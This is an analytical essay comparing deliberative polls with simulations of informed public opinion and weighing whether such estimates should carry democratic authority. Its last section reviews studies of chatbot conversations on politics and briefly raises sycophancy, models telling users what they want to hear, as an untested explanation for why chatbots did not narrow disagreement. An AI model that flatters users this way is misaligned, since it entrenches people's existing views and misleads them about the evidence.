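By August, EuroPolis participants had become more liberal on immigration, greener and more favourable to the European Union, while the control group had changed much less. Sanders tested five explanations for the difference, using eight attitudes:

| Explanation | How Sanders measured it | What it explained |
|---|---|---|
| Who attended | Weighted participants to match the control group in gender, education and interest in politics | Nothing: the estimated effect on tolerance of immigrants went from 0.38 points to 0.41 |
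| Knowledge | Change in score on a six-point quiz | No significant effect on any attitude |
| Quality of discussion | Average rating that members gave their group's discussions | No significant effect on any attitude |
| Conformity | Distance from the small group's average in April | The expected effect on one attitude, accounting for about 3% of the variation, and an effect in the wrong direction on another |
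| Experts, politicians, documents and informal conversation | Participants' ratings of how useful each was in clarifying their thinking | Experts affected one attitude and conversation another, each accounting for about 1% of the variation; politicians and documents affected none |

Sanders counted 72 possible effects in the analysis, of which four were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. He also tried measuring knowledge by the final score, as Luskin and colleagues had, and letting the effect of knowledge depend on the other factors, but neither changed the results much.

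These results are the clearest evidence against the claim that information drives the change, but they don't refute it. A six-point quiz is a crude measure of what someone learns in three days, and by August people may have forgotten facts that had changed their minds in May. Sanders notes that learning may also move people in opposite directions if it strengthens the views they already hold. Smets and Isernia, who also studied EuroPolis, found that predispositions mattered more than theories of deliberation suggest, and that their role varied with the issue.

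Sanders tested four of the explanations, all but the one about who attended, by comparing participants with each other. This method can detect a cause only if it affected some participants more than others. Suppose everyone hears an expert explain that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and everyone becomes half a point more tolerant. People who rated the expert 10 for usefulness would have moved no further than people who rated her 6, so the analysis would find no effect even though the expert caused the whole shift. In Manchester, all twenty groups moved together on two subjects, so causes that affected everyone alike may be important.

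Sanders suggests a different shared cause. Liberal-minded academics usually organise deliberative polls, and their outlook may influence the event however hard they try to be neutral. The rise in support for the EU is his best evidence, since the participants had come to discuss immigration and climate change. On a ten-point scale of how far they thought of themselves as European, their average rose from 7.11 to 7.53, while the control group's rose from 6.76 to 6.83. But spending three friendly days with people from all over Europe could have the same effect, even if no one wished to please the organisers.

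Two other findings make it less likely that the wish to please explains most of the change. In the August interviews, more than two months after people had gone home, tolerance of immigrants had risen slightly further. And at Tomorrow's Europe, opinion turned against enlarging the EU, according to Open Society Foundations' *Considered Opinions on Further EU Enlargement*, although supporters of European integration had helped to pay for the event. Participants eager to please their hosts would presumably have moved the other way. Sanders proposes testing the explanation directly by running otherwise identical events with a deliberately different ethos. Organizers could test the effect of slant in the briefing materials in the same way, by giving random groups versions that put different arguments first or leave some out.

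### How much of the change comes from information?

In the Manchester poll, average opinion on the punishment scale moved by 0.059, and people who answered every factual question correctly moved 0.075 further than people who answered none. If knowledge accounts for that whole difference, a rough estimate of information's share of the average shift depends on how much people learned.

Participants learned rather little, as measured by the quiz. Their average score rose by 9.7 percentage points, which would produce a shift of 0.097 × 0.075 = 0.007, or about 12% of the total shift. On the other three scales where knowledge mattered, the same calculation gives between 16% and 19%. These figures are probably too low, because the quiz had only seven questions, three of them about general politics, and did not cover most of what people could have learned about crime.

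Luskin and colleagues treat a high final score as a sign that someone learned a lot, whether or not the quiz measured that learning. By that reasoning, someone with a final score of zero learned nothing, and the equation predicts that this person would have moved by only 0.013. Information then accounts for the remaining 0.046, or 78% of the shift. The same method attributes nearly all of the shift on policing to information. These figures are probably too high, because they count knowledge people already had as if they had gained it from the poll.

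So the same data can support a share of one-eighth or nearly four-fifths for punishment, and a share of zero for the social causes of crime. Even one-eighth would be too high if high scorers changed their views more because they were more attentive or more open to persuasion.

There may be no single correct share of opinion change to attribute to learning. *How Deliberation Changes Policy Attitudes*, by Luskin and Mohanty, compared the effects of learning and of meeting a wider range of people at EuroPolis, and found that the two seem to work together. Suppose that either one alone would move opinion by one point, but both together move it by six. Removing learning would eliminate five of the six points, so learning would seem responsible for most of the change, even though it would produce only one point on its own.

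On present evidence, information probably causes some of the change on most issues, and likely a larger share on unfamiliar ones such as tax-sharing. No study supports an estimate as precise as one half. An experiment could give a better estimate by assigning some participants only the briefing materials, others the materials and the small groups, and the rest the full programme. Farrar and colleagues point out that organisers hesitate to do this because each person given a reduced programme leaves one fewer whose answers can show what the public would think after the full one.

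## Do the methods agree, and what kinds of opinion change?

Confounding can distort a simulation, and a slanted briefing or a charming expert can distort a deliberative poll. Because these sources of error differ, similar results from both methods for the same public would make each method more credible.

The two methods are hard to compare from published results because the simulations and the polls mostly cover different countries, years and questions. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, avoided this problem by applying both methods to one sample. If a deliberative poll's first questionnaire measures political knowledge, a researcher can run a simulation on the answers and then see how much the same people's opinions change when they deliberate. The respondents probably came from a British deliberative poll on political issues, whose data Sturgis had already used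 in his doctoral thesis, *Political attitudes* (2002).

### Two estimates from one sample

Under both methods, political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences in a range of prominent policy areas. Many of the individual changes cancelled out, so collective opinion usually shifted only modestly, but it shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues. Sturgis found that the two methods gave broadly similar estimates, in line with earlier simulations, and he takes this as some support for both.

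Statistically significant shifts in opinion can be modest. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions* cites Fishkin's finding of significant change on 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes in nine national polls. "Significant" here means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. If 300 people answer on a five-point scale and their individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, an average shift of 0.12 points, or 3% of the scale's length, is enough to be significant.

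Two methods can also look similar on average while disagreeing about the issues that matter most. Suppose both predict a two-point rise in support for eight policies. For two others, one method predicts a ten-point rise and the other a ten-point fall. The average disagreement across all ten policies is only four points, even though the methods predict opposite shifts on the only two policies where opinion moves much. Stronger evidence of agreement would be large predicted shifts on the same issues and in the same direction. With ten such issues, the methods would agree on the direction of eight or more by chance only about 5% of the time.

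The two methods can agree on total support but disagree about who would change their minds. If 45 of 100 residents support a rent subsidy, a simulation might predict that ten more would support it if they knew more, all of them poor tenants. A weekend of deliberation might also add ten supporters, but all of them affluent homeowners. Both methods would then put support at 55%, even though the simulation failed to predict whose minds would change.

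Even so, the similarity that Sturgis found is relevant to whether knowledge causes informed people's opinions to differ from those of less informed people. If upbringing explained all of the 12.5-point rise that the simulation predicted in the example of 1,000 people, teaching them more would not change their opinions. A ten-point rise after deliberation would then need another cause, such as group pressure, that happened to push opinion in the same direction and about as far. That coincidence could easily happen on one issue, but it is harder to believe if it happens repeatedly.

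However, a very close match between the two methods would be slightly suspicious, because there is no obvious reason why both should show exactly the same amount of opinion change. The simulation estimates the effect of years of following politics, while the deliberative poll estimates the effect of one weekend spent on one subject.

### What agreement can't rule out

Both methods could also be wrong in the same way. Let *t* be the shift in opinion that better information would really cause, *s* a bias that both methods share, and *u* and *v* the errors peculiar to each:

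simulated shift = t + s + u

deliberative shift = t + s + v

The difference between the estimates is *u* − *v*, so comparing them can't tell us the size of the shared bias, *s*. If the simulation gives a change of eight points and the deliberative poll gives nine, information might account for about eight points, or for only two, with shared bias adding six to both estimates.

Educated opinion is the most likely source of such a bias. Academics and journalists shape the quizzes, and the people who score well probably read the same newspapers and pick up the same opinions. Academics also help prepare the briefing materials and find the experts for deliberative polls. The model controls for education, but well-read people with little formal education may still have taken their views from the same sources as professors.

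Critics on the right and the left have distrusted the organisers of deliberative events. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) quote the American judge Richard Posner, who sensed "a power grab by the articulate class" in the deliberative-democracy movement. They also cite the economist Dean Baker, who called a set of 2010 public forums on the US budget a propaganda exercise and noted that a prominent conservative had helped to fund them.

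Some evidence from the small groups counts against this. In their study of 21 deliberative polls, Luskin and colleagues found that, if anything, groups moved very slightly away from the views of their socially advantaged members. So graduates probably don't persuade everyone else. But we can infer little from this about the experts and the briefing materials, which could sway graduates and non-graduates alike.

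### Is there a common direction?

If educated opinion biases both methods, their estimates should lean the way educated people do, which in many Western countries means more liberal on social questions and more pro-market on economic ones. Ahlstrom-Vij quotes a summary of the simulated shifts from Althaus's 2003 book. In that summary, a better-informed American public is less conservative on social issues, equal rights and the environment, but more conservative about morality and how much government should do. On foreign policy it is both more dovish and more interventionist, so it apparently wants the country to be active abroad but slower to use force.

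For deliberative polls, the broadest comparison is the one by Gastil and colleagues. They took 65 statements from polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark, on subjects from the Iraq war to the British monarchy. Trained coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how far each statement expressed five outlooks. Gastil and colleagues then correlated these ratings with the change in support for each statement. A positive correlation means that participants moved towards statements expressing that outlook:

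| Outlook | Correlation with change in support |
|---|---|
| Liberalism, as opposed to conservatism | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism, as opposed to nationalism | 0.21 |
| Concern for sustainability | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism, as opposed to hierarchy | 0.17 |
| Collectivism, as opposed to individualism | 0.11 |

There is thus no sign of a general drift to the left, but 65 statements are too few to rule out a mild one. The correlation for liberalism has a margin of error of about 0.24 either way, so it could be as large as the one for cosmopolitanism. Cosmopolitanism accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how opinions changed, and its correlation is statistically significant only because Gastil and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The result for collectivism is weaker than they report, because the probability that chance would produce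 a correlation of at least 0.11 across 65 statements is about 19%, not the 9% they give.

The sample has other problems, some of which Gastil and colleagues point out. Fishkin's centre had published only the statements on which opinion changed significantly, so the analysis leaves out every question on which it did not. Many of the statements also overlap, so the 65 statements provide much less evidence than 65 separate questions would. Twelve concern the European Union or its currency, and these could have a large influence on the result for cosmopolitanism. Eight are about which source of electricity to pursue first. If participants switched from renewable energy to energy conservation, the analysis would record a move away from one sustainable option and towards another.

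Other deliberative polls can fill in some of the comparison:

| Issue | Simulated shift | Shift in deliberative polls | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | More dovish, more interventionist | More cosmopolitan across the 65 statements; to the left in America in One Room | Mostly |
| Equal rights | Less conservative | Slightly more egalitarian across the 65 statements; more support for felons' voting rights in 2023 and 2024 | Yes, on weak evidence |
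| Environment | Less conservative | Greener at EuroPolis and to the left in America in One Room, but no such trend across the 65 statements | Partly |
| Markets and the role of government | More conservative | To the right in America in One Room, but slightly more collectivist, if anything, across the 65 statements | Partly |
| Morality | More conservative | Too few questions to tell | Unknown |

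Most of these comparisons are between American survey respondents of the 1980s and 1990s and people who deliberated in other years, often in other countries. A conflict in the table may therefore mean only that the facts had changed. For example, someone well informed about costs in 1992 would have had good reasons to doubt renewable energy, but those reasons no longer held in 2019.

Participants in America in One Room moved to the right on economics and to the left on everything else, which fits the lean of educated people rather well, as do most of the simulated shifts. A shared bias would produce this pattern, but so would educated people holding these views because they know more, and we can't tell from the pattern which explanation is right. The exception is moral questions, where the simulation moved opinion in the conservative direction even though educated Americans tend to be more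 liberal than others. If the simulation simply gave everyone the views of the educated, it should have made opinion on these questions more liberal.

Deliberative polls could test that exception, but only two of the 65 statements concern family morality: whether to make divorce harder to get, and whether the breakdown of traditional values is the biggest problem facing the American family.

### Beliefs, means and values

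When someone changes her mind about a policy, she may have changed a factual belief, a judgement about which means will achieve her ends, or one of the ends themselves. The Choice Questionnaire gives a way to see the difference. A person's total for a policy is roughly the sum, over its consequences, of how likely she thinks each one is multiplied by how much it matters to her:

total = Σ (likelihood × importance)

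In the earlier example, a woman's total for a rent subsidy rose from −1 to +2 when she learned that landlords would not put up rents. Suppose she instead learns nothing about landlords but spends the weekend with a tenant who is struggling to pay rent. She comes to care more about people in his position and raises her rating for helping poor tenants from +6 to +9, which again brings her total to +2. A pollster who asks only whether she supports the subsidy will record the same change in both cases.

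To tell kinds of opinion change apart, a poll has to ask about beliefs and values as well as policies. Gastil and colleagues sorted their statements after the main analysis into 25 empirical claims, such as that free trade means more jobs, 21 policy recommendations and 19 personal opinions. The results were clearest for the empirical claims, where change in support had a correlation of 0.43 with cosmopolitanism and 0.53 with collectivism. With only 25 statements, the second correlation could be between about 0.2 and 0.8.

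Gastil and colleagues suggest that deliberation may be politically neutral and still promote certain values. Their results give only limited support for this, because the coders rated which outlook each statement suits, and people can change their minds about an empirical claim without changing their values. For example, a coder may reasonably rate "free trade means more jobs" as cosmopolitan, but a nationalist who wants jobs for his own country can come to believe it without becoming less nationalist. Gastil and colleagues also wonder whether their results reflect deliberative polls' emphasis on learning. An event built around discussing values might produce a different pattern.

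They also found a hint that participants moved towards liberal claims about the world but conservative policies. The correlations with liberalism were 0.32 for empirical statements and −0.26 for policy recommendations, but neither was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it would help explain why liberalism had no overall effect. It would also mean that people can accept their opponents' description of a problem and still reject their solution.

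The 19 personal opinions are poor evidence about basic values. One of them, for example, is approval of the No Child Left Behind Act, a US education law, which someone can approve of because she thinks it works. Of all the statements in the collection, the closest to a weighing of values is probably one from the Danish poll on the euro, that keeping the national currency matters more than possible economic gains. But even on that statement, a Dane might change her answer because she had come to expect larger gains.

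The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions*, published by the newspaper that ran the Manchester poll with Channel 4, reports that the share of participants who thought prison an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. Support for sending more offenders to prison also fell. People who want to reduce crime have good reason to want less use of prison if they stop believing it works. But average support for the death penalty did not change. Many people judge the death penalty by what they think murderers deserve, so learning about deterrence gives them little reason to reconsider.

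This is consistent with the weekend changing participants' judgements about means while leaving their values mostly unchanged. The poll can't confirm this, because it did not track what each person thought punishment was for. Participants also became more protective of a suspect's right to silence, perhaps because they learned how often innocent people confess, or because they came to care more about protecting the innocent.

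America in One Room is better suited to the question. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) sorts 72 of its questions into 47 on policy, nine on facts, seven on abstract values, five on the opposing party and four on people's confidence in their own political role. All 72 use a scale from 0 to 10, and the answers are public, so a researcher can compare how far each kind of opinion moved. If participants' answers about values stayed the same while their answers about policies moved, the change came mainly through beliefs. If both moved, it would matter whether the same people changed their answers on both.

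The questions about the opposing party show that different kinds of opinion need not move together. Democrats and Republicans each warmed to the other party by about 15 degrees on a 100-degree scale, but their opinion of the other side's knowledge and reasoning improved little. On questions such as whether people on the other side don't know enough or aren't thinking clearly, Wali and Tayyab calculate that hostility fell by only 0.21 points, with a margin of error of about 0.12. The fall was 0.37 among Republicans, 0.26 among independents and 0.07 among Democrats.

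How much we can learn about moral change from these measures depends on whether better information changes people's values. If it changes only their beliefs and their choice of means, a measure of informed opinion can help a government serve the values people already have, but it can't show whether they would keep those values after longer reflection. The simulations shifted many individuals' opinions even on abortion, but this doesn't necessarily mean that information changes values. People who follow politics may have had different convictions all along, and some disagreement about abortion is about facts.

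New facts can still produce changes that most people would call moral. Someone who has always thought it wrong to cause needless pain may stop boiling lobsters alive once she is convinced that they feel pain. Her behaviour and her view of boiling lobsters change, but the principle behind both stays the same. Another person might accept that lobsters feel pain but not think that it matters. That fact alone would not change his mind, and a deliberative poll would have to ask him about the principle before and after deliberation to find out whether something else had changed it.

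## Should hypothetical informed opinion carry authority?

A view that people would drop if they learned more is a weak guide to what they want. At the start of a 2003 deliberative poll on American foreign policy, participants thought the country should reduce or abolish foreign aid. Fishkin (2006), in *Strategies of Public Consultation*, reports that the share who knew or guessed that aid takes 1% of the budget or less rose from 18% to 64%, and that by the end a majority wanted to increase aid. A government that cut aid because of the first questionnaire would have been acting on a mistake about the budget.

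Ahlstrom-Vij goes further and claims that people's informed preferences are their real ones. He imagines a voter choosing between two economic policies that are identical except that one sharply reduces immigration. She picks that one because she wrongly believes less immigration would help the economy. If she learned of her mistake, she would choose the other policy, and she could reasonably say that the first was not what she really wanted. She would also regret her own choice more than a stranger's identical choice. He takes this as a sign that she had acted against what she preferred all along.

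The argument from regret is weak, because people also regret getting what they wanted. A man may be ashamed of having voted for a cruel law even though he knew what it would do, and his own vote troubles him more than a stranger's because he is responsible for it. But the immigration example is convincing without any appeal to regret. The voter wanted a stronger economy, and the policy she chose would not deliver one. The example works because we know both her aim and her mistake, whereas a statistical simulation identifies neither for any particular voter.

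### From recommending to deciding

Fishkin makes the most modest claim for informed opinion. He compares a deliberative poll to John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. He says both have "a kind of recommending force", meaning that the rest of the population ought to take the conclusions seriously but may still reject them.

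Officials may also choose to act on the recommendation. Between 1996 and 1998, participants in eight deliberative polls in Texas considered how to supply electricity. On average, the share willing to pay at least a dollar more a month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The state's utility commissioners, who had watched the discussions, later required customers in some districts to pay an extra 25 cents a month. The commissioners made that decision themselves and remained answerable for it. Fishkin credits the polls with making Texas the second-largest state for renewable energy.

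Ahlstrom-Vij describes a "modelled democracy" in which simulated informed opinion would decide elections. Everyone could still take part, but instead of casting a ballot, they would complete a long interview about their preferences and background, with a knowledge quiz. A simulation would estimate how each person would have answered if better informed, and those estimates would be added up to give the result. He thinks the idea deserves further study but doesn't claim that any country should adopt it yet. He also wouldn't use it for electorates of fewer than about 1,000 people. His model of the 2016 referendum estimates 67 quantities, which by a common rule of thumb requires at least 670 respondents.

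The political philosopher Jason Brennan (2016) proposes nearly the same procedure, with questions about policies as well as candidates. He calls it the "simulated oracle" and, elsewhere, "enlightened preference voting". He would like to see Denmark or New Hampshire try it.

The two proposals differ mainly in how they justify overriding the votes people would actually cast. Ahlstrom-Vij holds that informed preferences belong to the public, so governing by them is still popular rule. Brennan presents his system as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, and justifies it by the power voters have over one another. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post on Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, quotes Brennan's principle that citizens' ignorance or incompetence "justifies not granting them political authority over others". This is a stronger claim, and it doesn't depend on being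 right about voters' real preferences. A voter who disputed Ahlstrom-Vij's account of her preferences would therefore not have answered Brennan.

### What each position implies for the 2016 referendum

In Britain's referendum on EU membership, 48.1% voted to remain. Ahlstrom-Vij's three models put informed support for Remain between 51.9% and 55.7% among survey respondents, so the simulated majority favours Remain, although the actual majority voted to leave.

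On Fishkin's view, the result of the vote would stand, but he would recommend holding a deliberative poll beforehand, early enough for its arguments to reach everyone else. Australia held one before its 1999 referendum. By the end of the poll, 73% of participants intended to vote for a republic, but only about 45% of voters voted for one in the referendum, and Australia kept the monarchy.

Under modelled democracy, Remain would have won with 54.5% of the vote, or about 54% if the three models are averaged. Ahlstrom-Vij gets this result by imagining that the survey's respondents are the whole electorate and that the survey replaces the referendum. Brennan's system would use the same kind of estimate and presumably produce the same winner. But Ahlstrom-Vij could tell a disappointed Leave supporter that the country had got what it really preferred, while Brennan could tell her that people who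 knew too little had no right to take everyone else out of the EU.

Neither argument justifies overturning the referendum. People voted on the understanding that the ballots would decide, and both proposals would change the rules for future votes.

### Deferring to people who have changed

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, objects to giving deliberative polls the power to decide. Their defenders say that the participants mirror the public and that deliberation filters out uninformed opinion. Lafont replies that this filtering makes the participants less representative. They may think like the rest of the public before the event, but if deliberation has worked, their views differ afterwards. A citizen who did not take part would have to defer to the participants because they are like her, even though they no longer share her views on the issue being decided.

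The citizen might have changed her mind too, but she can't assume so, because the minority who disagreed on Sunday had heard the same arguments as the majority. In one of Lafont's examples, someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. The majority of a random sample might side with either group. The citizen could study the arguments to find out which side she would have taken, but then she would be relying on her own judgment.

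Fishkin replies that deference need not be blind, because a good deliberative poll shows why opinion changed. At a 2011 poll in Japan, support for replacing the state pension with individual investment funds fell from 69% to 29% as participants considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. People who did not take part can consider whether that risk worries them too. Fishkin adds that governments have to follow some majority, and a thoughtful one is better than an inattentive one. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which all voters could discuss the issues in small groups before an election. Fishkin concedes that the cost would be massive.

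The Japanese example is a good reason to publish the results of deliberative polls, but a poor reason to make them binding. If the reasons behind the results persuade people, they can vote accordingly. If not, binding results would put them back in the position Lafont describes. The case for giving a simulation authority is weaker still, because it produces a percentage without any reasons to examine.

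Lafont would still use deliberative polls to challenge majorities. A minority can point out that a representative sample adopted its view after hearing both sides, which is more persuasive than insisting that it is right. She wants such results to reopen public debate, and she thinks that lasting improvements in policy require persuading the actual public.

### Power over the quiz and the briefing

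People who write the briefing materials or the quiz gain power when the results carry authority. In the Texas polls, advisory groups representing all the relevant interests supervised the briefing materials, the questionnaires, the agenda and the choice of experts. This makes it hard for one company to slant the event, but it does less to prevent the omission of an option that none of the interested parties likes.

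Ahlstrom-Vij replies that researchers can draw on decades of surveys when choosing quiz questions. Ahlstrom-Vij also defends trivial-looking questions on the grounds that they only have to indicate political knowledge. That is reasonable in a survey, where nobody gains by memorising the answers, but in an election parties would have a strong reason to teach the answers to their supporters.

In the example of 1,000 people, the simulation put support for a policy at 58%. Suppose the policy's opponents teach the quiz answers, and nothing else, to 100 people in Group A who scored badly and oppose the policy. Group A now appears to have 250 well-informed members instead of 150, but still only 105 of them support the policy, or 42%. Simulated support in the whole population falls to about 41%, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers could keep the questions secret and change them each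 time, but then the public couldn't check them in advance, and whoever wrote them would have even more power.

The same example raises doubts about how universal the vote in modelled democracy would be. Only the opinions of the 450 well-informed people affect the 58%. The other 550 count only towards the size of their groups, so all of them could switch sides without changing the result.

With more than two levels of knowledge, a low scorer's support for a policy can even reduce the policy's simulated support. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of people with quiz scores of zero, half marks and full marks, and that 40%, 50% and 60% of them support a policy. A straight line through these figures gives simulated support of 60% at full marks. If support among the zero scorers rises to 70%, overall support rises from 50% to 60%, but the best-fitting line now slopes downwards and simulated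 support falls to 55%.

Ahlstrom-Vij expects people to accept the results because the interviews would gather their views in far more depth than a ballot does. He cites research suggesting that people accept decisions that go against them if they feel heard. But they might feel differently once they understood how the model treats their answers.

The characteristics that the model holds constant may also fail to capture a group's experience. That causes error in a survey, and in an election it would also transfer power. In the town with the rent subsidy, the ten poor residents who understood the proposal would in effect cast the votes of all fifty.

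The philosopher David Estlund worries more generally that some unmeasured trait might accompany education and outweigh its benefits. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that if the mere possibility of hidden bias made a system illegitimate, no electoral system would be legitimate, since low turnout and partisan redistricting distort ordinary elections too. This is a good answer to a vague suspicion, but the doubts about simulations are more specific. Studies that followed the same American voters over time found no detectable effect of information by election day. A simulated informed electorate also casts no ballots that officials could recount to settle a dispute. *Finding the Epistocrats* questions whether an imperfect epistocracy would do better than democracy at all, though it concedes that the question needs more evidence.

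### Agreeing and being likely to agree

Even a perfectly accurate estimate would not amount to consent. Keren examines the analogy with patients who can't decide for themselves. If doctors are certain that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would refuse a blood transfusion, they should withhold it, even if he needs one. This puts his own values ahead of his own interests. But when a government follows a hypothetical majority against the public's interests, it sacrifices some people's interests for other people's values. Keren also quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". For example, you have no right to my house just because I would have sold it to you for a fair price.

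A hypothetical vote may not express the majority's principles either. Applied to three well-informed residents considering the rent subsidy, Keren's argument looks like this:

| | Would it help poor tenants? | If so, should the town pay? | Supports the subsidy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's views are consistent, and each of the two claims that together favour the subsidy has majority support. Yet most residents oppose the subsidy, because only Ann accepts both claims. Actual votes can produce the same conflict, but Keren argues that an actual vote commits a community in a way that a hypothetical one doesn't, and that many of democracy's benefits come from people actually taking part.

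Brennan accepts that proving someone would like something does not justify forcing it on her. According to Bet On It, one of his examples is making a person listen to a Celine Dion album that she would certainly love. His case therefore has to rest on the harm that ignorant voters do to others. That harm may be a reason to limit their power, but giving that power to a simulation would need a further argument.

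If informed preferences are people's real preferences, it is also unclear why only votes should be corrected. Caplan raises this question on Econlib, where he calls himself a fan of the simulations and admits that their results tend to suit his libertarian views. He suspects that consumers who knew more about finance would buy more index funds. He has no objection in principle to extending the method to consumers and workers, but he advises caution, partly because individual tastes matter more when each person can buy something different. In markets, people also often learn about things because they already like them. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, probably because they liked reptiles to begin with. Ahlstrom-Vij would leave choices such as whom to marry alone because they mainly affect the person choosing, whereas votes affect everyone.

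### How accurate must the estimate be?

Estimates of informed opinion can be useful without being binding. For example, a rough estimate is enough to judge whether a change in public opinion is an improvement. Suppose researchers estimate that 60% of a better-informed public would support an aid programme, give or take eight points. If actual support rises from 35% to 45%, it has moved closer to informed opinion, because even the low end of the estimate is 52%.

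Keren suggests a similar use when the public disagrees with scientists. If informed citizens agree with the scientists, the public's disagreement probably comes from a lack of knowledge. If informed citizens still agree with the public, the scientists should look for another explanation, such as distrust or different interests.

Advice to voters requires more accuracy. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* recommends voting as you would if you were fully informed. To follow this advice, a voter needs to know what informed people with her values think, and a national total may mislead her. In the earlier tax-cut example, information reduced overall support by five points but raised it among conservatives by 25. A conservative who took the overall fall as a reason to oppose the cut would have moved in the wrong direction. But she could still look at the reasons on each side and ignore the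 advice.

People can't ignore a binding decision, so the estimate behind it has to identify the majority correctly. Simulated shifts in elections average only a few points, so they would mostly change the outcome of close votes, where an error of a few points could also change the winner. If knowledge caused only half of the effects that Ahlstrom-Vij estimated for the referendum, Remain's share of the actual vote would rise to between 49.4% and 51.3%, and the winner would depend on whether the model held authoritarian attitudes constant.

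## Does discussion with an AI move opinion as deliberation does?

Few people will ever take part in a deliberative poll, but many already discuss politics with chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 people just after Britain's 2024 general election. They estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their choice. If these conversations change opinions as deliberation does, they could give millions of people some of the benefit of a deliberative weekend. But chatbots could also spread the same political slant to all of those people.

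### Testing chatbots against deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses past deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people. It takes 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 29 came from the America in One Room series and deal with taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 came from a forum on chatbots held with Meta, including one on whether chatbots should be as humanlike as possible.

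The experiment had 4,088 participants in the United States, recruited online. Each person rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, then exchanged written messages with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers randomly assigned about three-quarters of the participants to discuss their topic and the rest to discuss travel. They didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, and they gave participants an editable opening message that asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

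For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). Among people who had discussed travel, there was no clear association for either set of proposals (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

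A p-value measures how surprising an association would be if only chance were at work, not how strong the association is. Hewitt and colleagues chart the correlations but don't give the figures. If their tests treated the proposals as independent, the p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, which would leave more than four-fifths of the variation in the chatbots' effects unexplained. This estimate is rough because, if the tests allowed for overlap between proposals on the same topic, the same p-values would probably correspond to higher correlations. Sampling error in both sets of changes also makes any real association look weaker than it is.

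The travel group makes it less likely that the association comes from answering the questions twice or simply from using a chatbot. Chatbot use is a plausible explanation because more than half the proposals are about chatbots, and ten minutes with one might change someone's views on how they should behave. But the travel group was only a third as large as the other, so an association of the same strength would have been harder to detect in it. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the associations differ, and a direct comparison of the two would be more convincing.

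About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. On the 0–10 scale, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include random changes like those Converse found in ordinary surveys.

### The same average, a different spread

Deliberation in the polls reduced disagreement, but the chatbot conversations did not. The standard deviation of people's answers, which measures how widely opinions are spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room proposals and by 0.10 on the other proposals. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed with the chatbots (+0.03, p = 0.71).

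Neither result is conclusive. Hewitt and colleagues found a clear rise in spread between answers given before and after the conversations, but the difference between this rise and the change in the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). They also had not planned in advance to compare the parties. Still, there is no sign in this evidence that talking to a chatbot brings people closer together as a deliberative poll does.

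A made-up example shows how two processes can produce the same average change and opposite effects on disagreement. Suppose half the public opposes a proposal and half supports it:

| | Opponents' average | Supporters' average | Overall average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| After opponents hear a good reason they had not considered | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| After everyone moves equally | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
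| After each side hears mostly agreement, and supporters gain more from it | 2.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

The last three rows would look identical if we compared only overall averages. In the last row, however, half the public has moved away from the opinion it might have held with better information.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, models telling users what they want to hear, may explain why the chatbots did not reduce disagreement, but they did not test this. Some of their results suggest that sycophancy can't be the full explanation, since the association with the polls remained when they looked separately at people with different party loyalties or different starting opinions. Luettgau and colleagues also found that telling a model to support users' existing beliefs made no detectable difference to what people believed after using it, although the ordinary model may already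 have been somewhat sycophantic. A simpler explanation is that chatbot users, unlike participants in a deliberative poll, don't spend a weekend with people from the other party.

### What a matching direction can show

Hewitt and colleagues argue that if chatbots change opinions in the same way as deliberative polls, this is some reason to think the chatbots' influence is good. People who disagree about tax policy can still accept this standard, because they only have to trust deliberation, not agree on where opinion should end up. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no process is free of bias. If the polls lean towards educated opinion, the standard will too. Chatbots may share that lean, since they have learned from a great deal of text by academics and journalists, perhaps including published accounts of the polls.

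Random assignment alone can't identify which part of a conversation changed someone's mind. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are randomly assigned to the same kind of conversation with a chatbot. Their conversations would probably be very different. The experiment can show the effect of being assigned to talk to the chatbot, but separating the effects of what each person heard requires further assumptions.

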